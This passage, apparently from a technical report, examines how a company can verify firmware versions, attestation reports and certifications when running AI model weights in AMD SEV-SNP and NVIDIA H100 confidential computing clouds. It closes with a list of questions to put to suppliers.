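For AMD's processor, the last step fails. Eisoldt and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs*, list what a SEV-SNP report contains. It has a "TCB version" that describes the firmware and hardware the TEE depends on, a measurement of the virtual machine's initial state and, in some cases, an identifier for the chip. The certificate uses a different label for a different piece of firmware, and other documents about the same server add more labels:

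| Where the version appears | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Genoa certificate | 0000000DFIPS2001 |
| Turin security policy | Hardware C1-1-3D0A, firmware 003D0306 |
| SEV-SNP attestation report | A TCB version |
| NVIDIA's configuration template | SNP firmware 1.55 or later |
| Thomas-Krenn's list of AMD fixes | A version of AGESA, the start-up firmware that AMD gives to board makers |
| The motherboard | BIOS 3.8, for one board |

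The last row comes from Thomas-Krenn's *Security advisories on AMD-SB-3023*, which covers a later group of flaws. AMD's Genoa policy offers no way to convert the module's version into a TCB version. Inside a virtual machine, the `dmidecode` command reads tables that the hypervisor supplies, so a dishonest provider could falsify them. According to AMD, the module on Turin returns its version in response to an internal function call. A customer has no obvious way to make that call.

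The processor model is also hard to check. The certificate names models such as the 9654, but the report fields that Eisoldt and colleagues list don't include a model number. Suppliers' documents can also be misleading. NVIDIA's template describes the EPYC 9555 as Genoa, although its number puts it in AMD's 9005 series, which is Turin. Neither AMD certificate lists the 9555 among its tested models.

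The comparison should work better for the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation software reads the GPU's firmware version from the report, in the same "96.00" style as the release notes. If certificate 5446 uses that style too, the company can compare the reported version directly with the certified one.

The company chooses its own guest library, so it already knows the version. Proving that version to the key store is harder, because SEV-SNP's launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, the first program to run in the virtual machine. If the cloud provider supports it, measured direct boot adds hashes of the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line to the measurement. The command line can include a hash of the whole disk image, so a change to the library would change the measurement.

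If the match with a certificate fails, the company can still check that the TCB version includes AMD's known fixes. This is the only version check available for the isolation firmware.

### What does the cloud provider still control?

Eisoldt and colleagues examined whether customers of the large clouds can use them without trusting the provider. In early 2025 they analysed four confidential virtual machine services and one container service from Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, which they chose for their market share. For each service, they asked how a customer can identify the virtual machine, whether the customer can reproduce the measurements in the attestation report, and whose software the customer has to trust. They assumed that the processors work correctly and left out side-channel attacks, so any hardware flaws would add to the problems they found.

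| Service | What the processor measures at launch | Can the customer reproduce it? | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machine (SEV-SNP) | Firmware and a management layer | No | The layer that stores reports and measures later software |
| Azure containers (SEV-SNP) | A small system that runs the containers | No | The agent that enforces the customer's rules |
| AWS virtual machine (SEV-SNP) | Firmware | Yes | The operating system image, which AWS modifies |
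| Google virtual machine (SEV-SNP) | Firmware | No | The firmware and the tool for measuring the operating system |
| Google virtual machine (TDX) | Firmware | No | The firmware, which also records later measurements |

In all five services, the customer had to trust the provider as well as the chipmaker. Most of the "no" answers arose because the software is closed source, so customers can only compare its hash with a value the provider publishes.

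Azure's virtual machines couldn't directly access the processor's attestation function. Azure's management layer requested one report at start-up and stored it. Customers couldn't add a random number to that report, so they couldn't be sure it was new. AWS had published its firmware's source code, and Eisoldt and colleagues could reproduce the measurement. But a closed AWS tool modified the customer's operating system image before launch. The customer couldn't export the modified image, and the report didn't cover it. Only Google's TDX service let customers uniquely identify a virtual machine by its measurements. With the other services, customers might not notice if a tampered virtual machine replaced theirs.

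Much of this provider software runs inside the confidential virtual machine. A certificate for SEV-SNP wouldn't cover it, however thorough the evaluation.

Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, the services are superfluous, since their whole purpose is to exclude the provider. That seems too harsh, because the company would still have to trust the provider, but probably fewer of its employees. A technician who controls one host would still have to break SEV-SNP to read the weights. Tampering with the provider's firmware requires someone who can change it and get the change deployed, and probably far fewer people can do that.

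The findings may also be out of date, since Microsoft was already developing an open-source version of its management layer. The study included no GPU services. NVIDIA's current documentation describes another option, in which an AI developer rents a dedicated host and runs its own software on all of it. The infrastructure owner is then outside the trust boundary, but the developer has to trust its own host software and administrators.

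### Evidence from outside the schemes

The most relevant evidence on isolation comes from Google's joint reviews with the chipmakers. In 2022, Google's security researchers published a review of the Secure Processor firmware on AMD's Milan chips. They had access to the source code and found 19 flaws, including misused cryptography and memory corruption, and AMD fixed them. A 2023 review of the first version of Intel's TDX took nine months and found 10 vulnerabilities, and a review of TDX 1.5 followed in 2025.

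These reports give details that certification reports usually leave out, such as what each flaw was and how the reviewers found it. But they have no pass mark, and nobody has to repeat the reviews when the firmware changes. The 2022 review covered Milan, so its findings are less applicable to the company's Genoa server. The RMP problem that AMD disclosed three years after the review also affected Milan, although it may have been outside the review's scope.

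Published source code lets anyone look for flaws at any time. AMD has released the source code for its SEV firmware, and Intel has released it for the TDX Module. NVIDIA's GPU system is proprietary, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* notes. Source code is much stronger evidence if a customer can build it and get the same hash as in the attestation report, as with AWS's virtual firmware, because otherwise the running code may differ from the published code. Published code may still have had no expert readers, whereas a certificate shows that a laboratory did a defined amount of work.

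SESIP and PSA Certified are certification schemes for the chips and software platforms in connected devices. SESIP, which GlobalPlatform publishes, has five levels, from a self-assessment up to resistance to the same attackers as AVA_VAN.5. PSA Certified, which Arm founded with several partners, begins with a questionnaire that a laboratory checks, and its higher levels include physical attacks. Both let a device maker reuse the chip's result, so they handle combinations of parts better than FIPS 140-3 does. But they were designed for much smaller chips than an EPYC processor or an H100, and neither is known to have certified SEV-SNP or NVIDIA's confidential mode. A SESIP or PSA certificate that a cloud provider presents may well belong to a small controller elsewhere on the motherboard.

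In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines a company's controls. A "Type 2" report covers whether those controls worked over a period, usually several months. For a cloud provider, they can include who may enter the data centre, how staff get administrator rights and who approves changes to firmware. No product certificate covers these controls. They matter here because AMD does not defend against probes on the memory bus, so that protection has to come from guards and access logs.

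SOC 2 auditors don't attack processors, and the provider helps decide which services and controls the audit covers. A SOC 2 report is evidence that the provider behaves well, but a company buys confidential computing so that it doesn't have to rely on that. A product certificate is more useful on this point because a chip's resistance to software attacks doesn't depend on who owns it.

### Questions for the supplier

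Each of these questions addresses a gap in the table of parts. Some are for the cloud provider, which may have to pass others on to AMD or NVIDIA.

1. Cryptographic coprocessor: which exact processor model will run the virtual machine, and did the server maker enable the FIPS module? The answer matters mainly to a buyer with a legal duty to use validated cryptography.
2. Isolation firmware: what is the lowest TCB version on any host that could run the virtual machine, and when did every host receive the fix for AMD-SB-3020? A date for a past flaw is better evidence than a promise about future ones.
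3. Memory encryption: who can open the server, and does the SOC 2 report cover that data centre?
4. Guest operating system: can the customer supply the firmware, kernel and disk image, and does the attestation report cover all three? If the provider supplies the firmware, can the customer rebuild it from source and get the same hash?
5. GPU: which firmware does the H100 run, and does certificate 5446 list it? The customer should also ask who can change the GPU's mode.
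6. Driver: does NVIDIA support this combination of driver, kernel and firmware, and who decides when to update it?
7. Link: does the security policy for certificate 5446 list the link's encryption as an approved service, and which validated module, if any, encrypts at the processor's end?
8. Attestation service: can the customer run its own, and can it put a random number in the report that the processor signs? If the provider insists on its own service, the customer has to trust the provider's verdict on the provider's machine.
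9. Key store: what are its certificate number and firmware version, and can the provider's administrators change the rules for releasing a key? If they can, the company should keep the key in a store that it controls, outside the provider's cloud.
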